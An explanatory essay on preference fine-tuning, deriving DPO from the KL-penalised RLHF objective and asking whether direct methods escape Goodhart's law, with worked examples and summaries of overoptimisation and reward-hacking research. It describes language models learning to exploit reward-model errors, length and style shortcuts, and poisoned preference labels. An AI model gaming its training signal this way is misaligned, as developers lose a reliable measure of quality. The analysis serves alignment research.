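# Does Preference Fine-Tuning Without a Reward Model Escape Goodhart's Law?

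## How models are trained on preferences, with and without a reward model

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers start with a model that already writes fluent answers, collect judgements about which of two answers is better, and adjust the model to write more answers like the preferred ones. These judgements form a preference dataset, in which each prompt has two responses and a label marking the one the rater preferred. The rater may be a person or another AI model.

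Models are trained on preferences because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to define one. For example, most readers can pick the better of two summaries, even though nobody has a formula for a good one. But training then aims at the recorded choices, which are only a stand-in for quality. Goodhart's law is the general warning that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

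In the older method, developers first train a separate reward model to predict raters' choices and score any response, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the raters' comparisons themselves. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). These methods have no separate reward model to optimize against, but whether that lets them escape Goodhart's law depends partly on how closely the two methods are related mathematically.

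### From one comparison to a score

Take a prompt, say a long Reddit post that needs summarising, and two summaries of it, y₁ and y₂. A rater picks y₁. To learn from that choice one needs an assumption about how choices come about, and both recipes usually borrow it from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r, its reward, and that the rater's choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

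P(rater picks y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the rater picks each summary half the time. If y₁ scores one point higher, the rater picks it 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, 95% of the time. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so only the differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful.

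The model is a simplification. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference learning, lists two common ways in which real raters depart from it: they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and they disagree with one another for reasons that no single score can represent.

### The route through a reward model

Reward-model RL, which most papers call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. They freeze one copy as the reference model, π_ref, and keep training another, the policy, π. Both are probability distributions over responses to a prompt, and π(y) is the probability that the policy gives response y.

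In the first stage they fit the reward model. Write y_w for the response that the rater chose and y_l for the one that lost. The network's parameters are adjusted by gradient descent to minimise

L(r) = −average of log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

over the dataset. The loss is small when the network scores winners well above losers. The network itself is often the reference model with one extra layer that outputs a single number.

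In the second stage the policy writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts probability towards responses that score well. The objective has two parts:

maximise [average of r(y) over responses the policy writes] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree, and it grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly the training objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety in the responses, and it keeps the policy near the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate, so the standard objective already contains a defence against a faulty reward model.

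### Taking the reward model out

DPO starts from the same objective. For any reward r, the policy that maximises it has an exact formula:

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. We can check the formula by solving it for r and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is π = π_r.

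A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model to gain reward. Suppose the reference model finds two responses equally likely and one scores a point higher. With β = 1, the best policy picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it picks the other response only about once in 22,000 times.

Researchers knew this solution well before DPO, but it was hard to use, since nobody can sum over every response that a language model might write. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

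r(y) = β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The troublesome Z is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z. It cancels:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β log(π_r(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π_r(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

The last step is to put this difference into the reward-model loss, with the policy under training in the place of π_r:

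L_DPO(π) = −average of log σ( β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) )

This loss depends only on the probabilities that the two language models assign to responses already in the dataset, so training needs no new responses and no reinforcement learning. The quantity β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) replaces the reward and is called the implicit reward. Discarding Z does no harm, because two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward can represent any reward function up to such a constant.

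Each update on this loss raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, weighted by σ(implicit reward of the loser − implicit reward of the winner). The weight is near zero for pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin and near one for badly misordered pairs. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

DPO's appeal comes from its first results, in which it summarized Reddit posts better than PPO did, with a much simpler training procedure. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. Human raters who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The comparison was small in scale, as the models had at most 6 billion parameters.

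*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) states in general form that the policy that minimises a direct loss is the same as the policy obtained by fitting a reward function to the same comparisons and then optimising perfectly against it with a KL penalty. Direct training therefore removes the separate reward model but, at the optimum, leaves its effect on the policy unchanged. Actual training runs use finite data and usually stop short of that optimum, so the theorem does not settle how the two methods behave in practice.

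### One loss for DPO, IPO and SLiC

Tang and colleagues also point out that fitting a reward to comparisons is a classification problem: given two responses, predict which one won. Counting the mistakes directly gives a loss that is awkward to minimise, so statisticians have long replaced the count with smooth or piecewise-linear convex functions. Each such function yields a direct preference method. Write Δ for the implicit reward of the winner minus that of the loser. The common form, which Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) also use in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, is

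L(π) = average of g(Δ), with g convex

and the choice of g determines the method.

| Method | g(Δ) | Effect on the margin Δ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(Δ) | Pushes it up without limit, ever more weakly |
| IPO | (Δ − 1)² | Pushes it towards 1 from either side |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − Δ) | Pushes it up to 1, then stops |

The table simplifies the history. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) began with a different aim, which was to maximise the probability that the policy's response is preferred to one from a fixed comparison policy, without assuming a Bradley-Terry reward. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the IPO loss as the squared gap between the difference in log-ratios and 1/(2τ), where τ is the coefficient on IPO's own KL penalty. Setting β = 2τ turns this loss into (Δ − 1)², apart from a constant factor.

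SLiC, short for sequence likelihood calibration, has changed more from its original form. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to human feedback as a simpler alternative to PPO that can learn even from raters' comparisons of another model's output. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) gives the original loss as a hinge, max(0, ·), applied to plain log-probabilities, with no reference model and an added term that keeps the winner's probability high. An experiment that uses the form in the table therefore tests a close variant of the original SLiC.

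### What happens when a policy optimises a reward model too hard

The standard measurement of overoptimization, a known weakness of reward-model RL, comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring it had been expensive because checking whether answers are really improving takes many human judgements at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth, the "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as the winner. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which was not used directly to train the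 policy.

They optimised with PPO, in most runs without the KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, without training the policy. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting policy as d = √KL. With the gold score set to zero at the start, the fits were

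reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b · log d)

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b · d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, a governs the early gain and b the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), exactly half the distance at which the whole gain has vanished. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks earlier in relative terms, at 1/e or about 37% of that distance, and has a long decline. (Raheja and Pochhi print it as a quadratic in √KL, but the original has the logarithm.)

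Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10. Their formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at the origin, and they say it probably fails near there.

Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimisation, and b shrank smoothly as proxy size increased. More comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 predicted the labels little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, and it peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Most surprisingly, the KL penalty, which is meant to prevent overoptimisation, raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. In effect, the penalty stopped training early. Gao and colleagues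 warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to optimisation moving the policy towards responses unlike those the proxy was fitted on. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for example, a proxy may keep scoring length highly long after extra length stops helping. The experiment cannot detect a second kind of failure, in which a human rater picks an answer that merely looks better, because its labels are correct by construction. Gao and colleagues name this as the experiment's main limitation.

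Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They find that, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Extra data therefore helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M only from about 2.5 to 3.6. With noiseless labels, this form fitted the peak gold scores closely (R² between 0.97 and 0.99). With noisy labels it fitted a little less well, and for the smallest proxy a plain log M fitted about as well. All of these tests selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written, so they don't show how a policy behaves under training.

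Aouad and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gain from M comparisons that applies to any policy using them, with or without a reward model. Their setting is stylised, since each response's quality is an independent random draw and a comparison therefore gives no information about responses outside it. In this setting, removing the reward model cannot raise the limit. The limit does not determine whether the gain from a direct method falls after reaching a peak.

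In the dialogue experiment of their 2023 paper, Rafailov and colleagues saw DPO's win rate drop slightly late in training. At the end of the paper, they asked whether this was over-optimisation, the same fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues had measured. In Gao's experiments, the policy was trained to raise its score from a separate reward model and learned to exploit that model's errors. The question is whether the same thing can happen with DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit.

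## What counts as a Goodhart effect when there is no reward model

Gao and colleagues could recognise over-optimisation by comparing a proxy score with a gold score, but a direct method has no separate proxy score. In their 2024 paper on direct methods, Rafailov and colleagues report a decline in quality much like the one in reward-model RL, yet they concede that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for such methods. Whether Goodhart's law applies to these methods depends first on what counts as the measure.

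*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a general definition in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Applying this to preference training requires identifying the target, the measure and the optimisation pressure. The target is the true reward, meaning the average quality of the model's answers to new prompts. The measure is harder to identify. The pressure comes from gradient descent and grows with more training steps and smaller β.

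### Labels, loss or implicit reward

Training changes how well the policy agrees with the labels the raters supplied, so this agreement is a better candidate for the proxy than the labels themselves, which are fixed. One can measure it as ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward.

The training loss is a finer version of the same count because it also depends on the size of the margin between winner and loser. Gradient descent lowers this loss directly, and the loss has a value at every step. However, it depends only on responses in the dataset.

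The implicit reward looks most like a reward model's score because it gives a value to any response, including those that no rater saw. But it is a strange measure of progress, because its average over the policy's own responses is exactly β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), by the definition of the KL divergence. This average rises whenever the policy moves away from the reference model, in whatever direction, so a policy that had drifted into writing nonsense would have a high average implicit reward.

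Averaging over the preferred responses in the dataset doesn't help either. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on these responses before direct training begins, so they resemble the model's own output. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average of log(π/π_ref) over them is then roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start and negative afterwards. In their experiments, the win rate at first improved as this average fell.

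Treating the implicit reward as what training optimises against raises a deeper problem. The implicit reward depends on the policy, so it changes with every update, whereas a separate reward model stays fixed while the policy trains. By DPO's starting formula, every policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward under the KL penalty, so exploiting errors in that reward cannot improve the policy's score on this objective.

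The training loss is therefore the best choice of measure, and the implicit reward explains how minimizing that loss can affect responses outside the dataset. But the loss is a poor guide to quality. Rafailov and colleagues plotted the loss and ranking accuracy of many checkpoints against win rates judged by GPT-4, and found little or no relationship for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive link between accuracy and win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. A near-zero correlation doesn't prove a Goodhart effect, because it could appear if quality rose and then fell while the loss kept improving, or if the loss had never had much to do with quality.

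### Overfitting, over-optimisation and reward hacking

Some declines in quality have nothing to do with Goodhart's law. For example, if the learning rate is too high, the loss may climb and the model may start repeating itself. This is a failed run rather than a Goodhart effect, because the measure got worse along with the quality.

In overfitting, by contrast, the training loss does improve. The model learns chance patterns in its training comparisons, so it gets better at predicting those labels but worse at predicting held-out labels from the same source. Gao and colleagues regard this as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is a score on a finite sample and the target includes performance on data outside that sample.

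Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, distinguish over-optimisation from overfitting because over-optimisation is "a causal or counterfactual phenomenon". Once the policy starts writing responses outside the compared pairs, we need to know how the rater would have judged them, and a preference dataset doesn't record that. Suppose every comparison in a dataset of travel advice involves short itineraries, and the trained model starts to write long ones with hotels that don't exist. The held-out comparisons also contain only short itineraries, so the model may rank them well and its held-out loss may look healthy, and someone would have to read the long itineraries to find the invented hotels.

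The two can therefore come apart, and they can also occur together:

| | Loss on training comparisons | Loss on held-out comparisons | Quality of new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training failure | Stalls or rises | Stalls or rises | Often falls |
| Overfitting | Falls | Rises | May fall |
| Over-optimisation | Falls | May rise or fall | Falls |

Reward hacking has a formal definition, due to Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J₁(π) be the average reward that policy π earns under one reward function and J₂(π) the average it earns under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

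J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy is unsafe if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Very few proxies are safe by this standard. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and a proxy scores them 0, 2 and 3. A policy that picks the worst or the best response with equal probability averages 1.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always gives the middle response gets 2 on the proxy and a true reward of 1. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, even though the proxy ranks all three responses correctly.

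Skalse and colleagues prove that hackable proxies are the normal case. If the set of policies has volume, as does the set of all policies that give every response some probability, and neither the proxy nor the true reward is constant, then the proxy is unhackable only if it orders the policies exactly as the true reward does. Finite sets of policies also allow non-constant unhackable proxies that don't match the true reward's ordering exactly. The original theorem for finite sets needed a correction, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies the missing condition. In the single-response setting, the policies' response probabilities must not all lie on one line. Language models fit neither theorem neatly. Their policies vary continuously, but a model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so the set of policies it can represent has no volume. For infinite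 sets without volume, Skalse and colleagues give one example in which an unhackable proxy exists and one in which their attempt to build one fails.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a proxy can be hackable even if training never finds the harmful change, and they call their own definition of hackability "arguably too strict". The definition also compares two fixed reward functions, whereas the implicit reward changes during training.

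*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) defines reward hacking using a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. For a direct method, the natural base policy is the reference model. This definition sets a clear threshold, but it excludes much of the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. A policy whose win rate climbs from 40% to 60% and then falls to 50% has over-optimised, but the definition doesn't count this as reward hacking because the policy is still better than the model it started from.

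### Which failures need a search loop

Garrabrant listed four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and his paper with Manheim developed them. They matter here because direct training avoids any mechanism that needs a loop of writing responses, scoring them and adjusting the model.

**Regressional Goodhart** requires only noise and selection, so it can occur with a fixed dataset. If a hurried rater marks the worse of two summaries as the winner, training on that label favours the worse summary.

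In the simplest model, the proxy is the true value plus independent noise. Let both be normal and centred on zero, with equal variance, and take a response that scores u. Its true value and its noise add up to u. Since the two have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, neither has a larger expected share than the other, and the expected true value is u/2. Gao and colleagues give the general formula:

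expected true value = u · Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise))

A response that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. Half of the apparent gain is illusory, but the average true value still rises with the score. If this is the only effect, the highest-scoring response is still the best choice, as *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score did fall, so they inferred that either the noise had some other form or another mechanism was at work.

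The effect of noise depends on its form. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), if the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. Noise without heavy tails can also do harm if it is larger for some responses than for others. Suppose the true values have variance 1. Response A scores 3 with a noise variance of 1, and response B scores 2.5 with a noise variance of 0.25, because more raters judged it. By the formula, A has an expected true value of 3/2 = 1.5 and B has one of 2.5/1.25 = 2. Moving from B to A therefore raises the proxy but lowers the expected true value.

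*Embedded Agency* (2019) presents regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to overcome, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount for each score. The DPO loss contains no extra discount for a response that raters have judged only once. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove that this can make a policy worse. In one of their constructions, a model chooses among three responses and starts with the best policy available to it, but the dataset has few comparisons involving the best response. With a probability of at least about 10%, that response loses by chance, and the policy that minimises the DPO loss then has a true reward more than 0.1 below the starting policy's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result holds for every value of β. They call this Type II reward hacking. In Type I, a poor response wins by chance and gains too much probability. Both types can arise from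 the loss and a fixed set of labels, without any search for errors.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimisation leads into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, answers with one caveat might beat answers with none in the comparisons, and the trained model might then attach six. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The learned rule may be too simple because the data covered a narrow range. Or the rule may be right within that range while the relationship changes beyond it, as when an instrument reads too low in winds above its design limit. *Embedded Agency* compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional Goodhart to interpolation. Extremal Goodhart requires something to push the policy out of the familiar range. A scoring loop can do that, and so can fitting a fixed dataset, which can shift probability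 towards unseen responses.

**Causal Goodhart** occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Suppose raters prefer answers with citations because careful writers tend to include them. A model that learns to add citations without taking more care will score higher on the proxy, but its answers will be no better. The effect requires an intervention. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, it disappears if one only selects among existing cases by their proxy values. Best-of-n sampling does this with finished answers. Training is an intervention because it changes what the model writes, so a misleading correlation in a fixed dataset is enough to produce the effect.

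**Adversarial Goodhart** requires another agent with goals of its own. A company that wants its product recommended could submit comparisons in which the answer naming the product always wins. This would corrupt the dataset before training begins, without any feedback loop. For a policy to game the measure itself, it would have to influence how its responses are scored, and in offline training nobody scores them. Of the four failures, a fixed dataset rules out only this one during training. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such strategies even with a reward model to attack.

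### A test for direct methods

A Goodhart effect occurs when true quality falls while the chosen measure improves. For a direct method, the measure is the training loss. Both quantities have to be tracked over the same increase in optimisation, either across checkpoints from one run or across runs with progressively smaller β. Across runs, the loss needs checking at each setting, since a smaller β doesn't guarantee a better fit to the labels.

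This test is narrower than Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. It excludes the u/2 case because the true value still rises there, but more slowly than the proxy. Overfitting counts as a Goodhart effect if the answers get worse, and the held-out loss then helps identify the cause.

A falling win rate alone doesn't establish a Goodhart effect, because without the loss one cannot rule out a failed training run. Chance could also hide or create a slight late drop like the one in DPO's first dialogue experiment, since a win rate near 50% on 250 test prompts has a 95% margin of error of about six points either way. The win rate may also fall because the judge model penalizes long answers more than the raters did, even where the raters would have seen an improvement. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the raters, the win rate may rise steadily while true quality falls.

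## The argument that a fixed dataset removes the moving target

A fixed dataset closes off one route for Goodhart's law: no policy can game a scorer during training if training never calls one. Some researchers go further and suggest that it closes off the rest. Written out step by step, the argument is:

1. In reward-model RL, the policy keeps writing new responses, and training rewards it for the reward model's errors on them.
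2. A direct preference method computes its loss only on a fixed set of pairs.
3. So nothing in direct training searches for errors.
4. So the Goodhart effect disappears.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) come close to this argument in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, which proposes a method against over-optimisation in reward-model RL. In an appendix, they explain why they treat DPO as a separate case. DPO learns only from the labels in its dataset, and no reward model scores responses that the policy generates while exploring, so the reward over-optimisation they study "does not arise in this context". In the same appendix, they mention that DPO has other problems, including overfitting to the training pairs and a bias towards responses unlike those in the data. They claim only that DPO lacks one mechanism of over-optimisation, which is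 a weaker claim than step 4.

Other papers make milder versions of this argument. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the reward model in RL must generalise to responses it never saw, and write that DPO addresses this weakness "by eliminating the reward model". Later in the same survey, however, they report that DPO still over-optimises. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) introduces DPO as a response to several difficulties with reinforcement learning, including reward hacking. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) describes fully online training as vulnerable to reward hacking, and a few offline rounds, each on freshly sampled responses, as "much less likely" to produce it.

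### Two meanings of "moving target"

In the literal sense, a target moves when the rule for scoring responses changes. This doesn't happen within one round of reward-model RL, because the reward model stays frozen. A summary that scores 2.3 at the first update would still score 2.3 at the last.

The moving target is the set of responses that the policy tends to write. Rafailov and colleagues describe the reward model in this stage as "continuously queried using unseen model samples", and step 1 of the argument is about these queries.

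Dai and colleagues measured the effect by training a 7-billion-parameter language model with PPO against a frozen proxy reward model. To build their proxies, they had an 8-billion-parameter gold model relabel 30,000 comparisons and fitted smaller reward models to those labels. They called a response unsupported if it contained a token that, judging by the proxy's training data, should not occur at that point in the text. They then paired the policy's responses with the starting model's responses to the same prompts and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same response. Over three runs, the two agreed on 72% to 76% of the supported pairs but only 58% to 62% of the unsupported ones, where chance agreement would be 50%. The share of unsupported responses rose during training, so the proxy became less reliable on the policy's responses even though its parameters stayed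 the same.

A further experiment makes it harder to attribute overoptimization to a moving target. Dai and colleagues trained two policies against the same frozen reward model and used GPT-4o as the judge. Ordinary PPO won 51% of comparisons with the starting model after 79 steps and 47% after 158, while its reward model score kept rising. The other policy, which was penalized for using unsupported tokens, won 58% and then 62%. PPO's four-point decline is small and may be partly due to chance. The final gap of about 15 points between the policies is much larger, and a change in the reward model can't explain it because both policies were trained against the same frozen one.

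In reward-model RL, the target literally moves only when developers retrain the reward model on newly labelled responses, and that usually helps. Huang and colleagues point out that online methods reduce over-optimisation by using fresh feedback to "iteratively improve the reward model". If a changing target were the problem, direct methods would suffer from it more than reward-model RL, because DPO's implicit reward changes with every update.

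Step 1 is therefore sound if we read it as claiming that the responses move while the scorer stays fixed. We still need to ask whether direct training avoids the harm this movement causes.

### What a fixed dataset does rule out

Step 2 is correct for offline methods. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes DPO's training distribution as fixed and independent of the policy. DPO therefore doesn't need importance sampling, which PPO uses to correct for training on responses generated by a slightly older version of the policy.

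A fixed dataset does keep the policy from finding and exploiting a reward model's errors. Suppose that a reward model for summaries gives a very high score to any summary that ends with "Hope this helps!", a phrase that no summary in its training data contains. In reward-model RL, the policy may write the phrase once by accident. The high score makes the phrase more likely, the next batch contains more of it, and before long every summary ends that way. DPO has no scorer to reward the accident, and no term in its loss concerns the phrase. A model trained with DPO might still pick up the phrase, but only as a side effect of fitting other text.

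Offline direct training doesn't try out new responses and reinforce the ones that a faulty scorer rates highly. But it still involves a search that can find raters' errors. Gradient descent searches for parameter settings that predict the labels well, and a rater's habitual mistake is as useful for predicting labels as anything else. If raters tend to pick the longer answer regardless of content, learning to prefer longer answers lowers the loss.

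Removing the scorer also leaves any misleading correlations in the comparisons. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that researchers have found reward hacking with both explicit and implicit reward models, and lists response length and style as typical shortcuts.

Some direct methods also sample and label new responses as they go, and for these step 2 is simply false.

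### Optimisation without a loop

Step 4 doesn't follow even if we grant step 3 in its narrow form, that no process tries out new responses and reinforces the high-scoring ones. Step 4 assumes that trying out responses is the only way to optimise a policy against a reward. But the KL-penalised objective has a formula for its best policy, and DPO's loss comes from that formula.

To see what this means for a policy in the middle of training, put its implicit reward, r̂(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), into the formula for the best policy:

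π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) = π_ref(y) · π(y)/π_ref(y) = π(y)

The result is the policy we started with, because its probabilities already add up to one and the normalising constant Z therefore equals 1. The policy is thus the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective when the reward is its own implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues wrote in 2023 that DPO fits an implicit reward "whose optimal policy is simply" the policy under training. *PILAF* (2025), a paper on how to sample responses for labelling, states the result for any policy. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* describes the finished DPO model as "simply a byproduct from training the reward model".

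This identity holds for every policy, including the untrained reference model, whose implicit reward is zero everywhere, so we cannot tell from it alone whether the reward is accurate or whether training has applied much optimization pressure. It matters because the DPO loss fits that same implicit reward to the labels. Each improvement in the fit changes the policy in the same step, and the new policy is already the best one for the new reward.

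Reward-model RL gives developers more control because they can fit a reward model closely and then stop PPO well before the policy maximizes the reward. Stopping DPO early leaves its implicit reward only partly fitted, but the policy is already optimal for that reward at the chosen β.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) call it "puzzling" that direct methods show a decline like the one in reward-model RL, even though they look like ordinary supervised learning of a reward followed by a fixed conversion from reward to policy. Part of the explanation is that the conversion is itself an optimisation step, which can be very aggressive.

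### An example with 80% agreement

Imagine a prompt with just two possible responses, A and B, and suppose that 80% of the labels favour A. Let Δ be the implicit reward of A minus that of B. The average DPO loss is

−0.8 · log σ(Δ) − 0.2 · log σ(−Δ)

and it is lowest when σ(Δ) = 0.8. This gives Δ = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. A separate reward model fitted to the same labels would learn the same gap. Substituting the definition of the implicit reward and solving for the policy's odds gives

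π(A)/π(B) = 4^(1/β) · π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)

With the same labels and the same reward gap, the policy still depends on β. With β = 1, the policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by 4. If the reference model was equally likely to give either response, the policy gives A 80% of the time, which matches the labels. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by 4^10, or 1,048,576, and gives B about one time in a million.

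Both values of β are ordinary. Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 in an experiment on writing positive film reviews. In the two-response example, a β of 0.05 would multiply the odds by about a trillion, and a β of 5 would multiply them by about 1.3.

Producing these odds required no loop. Reward-model RL would reach the same odds at its exact optimum, but would take longer.

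The multiplier is very sensitive to how far the labels agree:

| Share of labels for A | Reward gap | Odds multiplier at β = 1 | Odds multiplier at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 | 58 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 | 1 million |
| 90% | 2.20 | 9 | 3.5 billion |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99 | 9 × 10^19 |

If all the labels favour A, the DPO loss has no minimum. It keeps falling as Δ grows, so the ideal policy never gives B, whatever the value of β. This is not rare, since a pair with only one label is always unanimous. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports a similar criticism from the work that introduced IPO, which is that when preferences are deterministic or nearly so, DPO overfits the dataset and the KL term has little effect. In a real training run, the odds of A over B stay finite because the number of updates is limited and the same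 parameters serve many prompts.

IPO and SLiC move the policy less in the unanimous case. With 80% of the labels for A, the IPO loss is lowest at Δ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^6, or about 400. With unanimous labels, Δ is 1 and the multiplier is about 22,000. SLiC's hinge loss is lowest at Δ = 1 whenever A has a majority, whether that majority is 51% or 99%. Both losses therefore limit the gap within a pair, but they still shift probability towards whatever the labels favour without sampling any responses.

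*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that dropping the reward model makes matters worse, because a reward model usually keeps its scores within a range such as −3 to 3, while DPO's log-ratio has no limit. The contrast is less clear than that, because the layer that outputs a reward model's score is usually linear, which places no limit on the score. If the labels were unanimous, a reward model could also keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between the winner's score and the loser's. DPO's implicit reward for a response y can't exceed −β log π_ref(y), because a probability can't exceed 1. But it has no lower limit, so the gap can still grow without limit as the loser's probability approaches zero.

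### The comparisons are a measurement too

The main reply to the argument for escape is that a preference dataset is already a measurement of quality, so fitting the policy to it optimises that measurement. Somebody chose the prompts, some model wrote the responses, and raters with limited time picked the winners. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that reward models and direct losses both learn from "finite, noisy, and ambiguous feedback", and that strong optimisation of either can take the policy to places where the feedback gives little guidance. Holding the measurement fixed doesn't make it more accurate. If a school sets the same exam every year, its teachers can still teach to the test.

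Chance alone can distort what the model learns. Suppose raters overall are evenly divided between responses A and B, and ten of them label the pair. About 11% of the time, they will split 8 to 2 or more unevenly. Given an 8–2 split, DPO with β = 0.1 and enough training would multiply the odds of one response over the other by about a million relative to the reference model, even though the two are equally popular.

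The reply shows that direct methods are exposed to Goodhart's law, but not that they suffer as much from it as reward-model RL does. The harm could well be smaller, since direct training lacks the cycle that turned one accidental "Hope this helps!" into a habit. Dai and colleagues found that DPO's responses beat PPO's in 62% of comparisons, which they attributed to severe over-optimisation by PPO. However, their standard PPO baseline had no KL penalty, so it was unusually free to drift. DPO won only 26% of comparisons with their own method, which also trains against a reward model but penalises unsupported tokens. Also, a win rate at the end of training can't show whether DPO's quality had peaked earlier.

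The two-response example also shows why we can't tell the size of the harm from the training procedure. Suppose A is the better response, with a true reward of 1 against 0 for B, and the reference model produces each half the time. The average true reward then starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.8 with β = 1 and to almost 1 with β = 0.1. Now suppose B is the correct answer, and A is a confident mistake that misled most of the raters. The average again starts at 0.5 but falls to 0.2 with β = 1 and to almost 0 with β = 0.1. The labels, the loss and DPO's final policy are the same in both cases.

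## How preference labels depart from human judgement, and what training does with the gap

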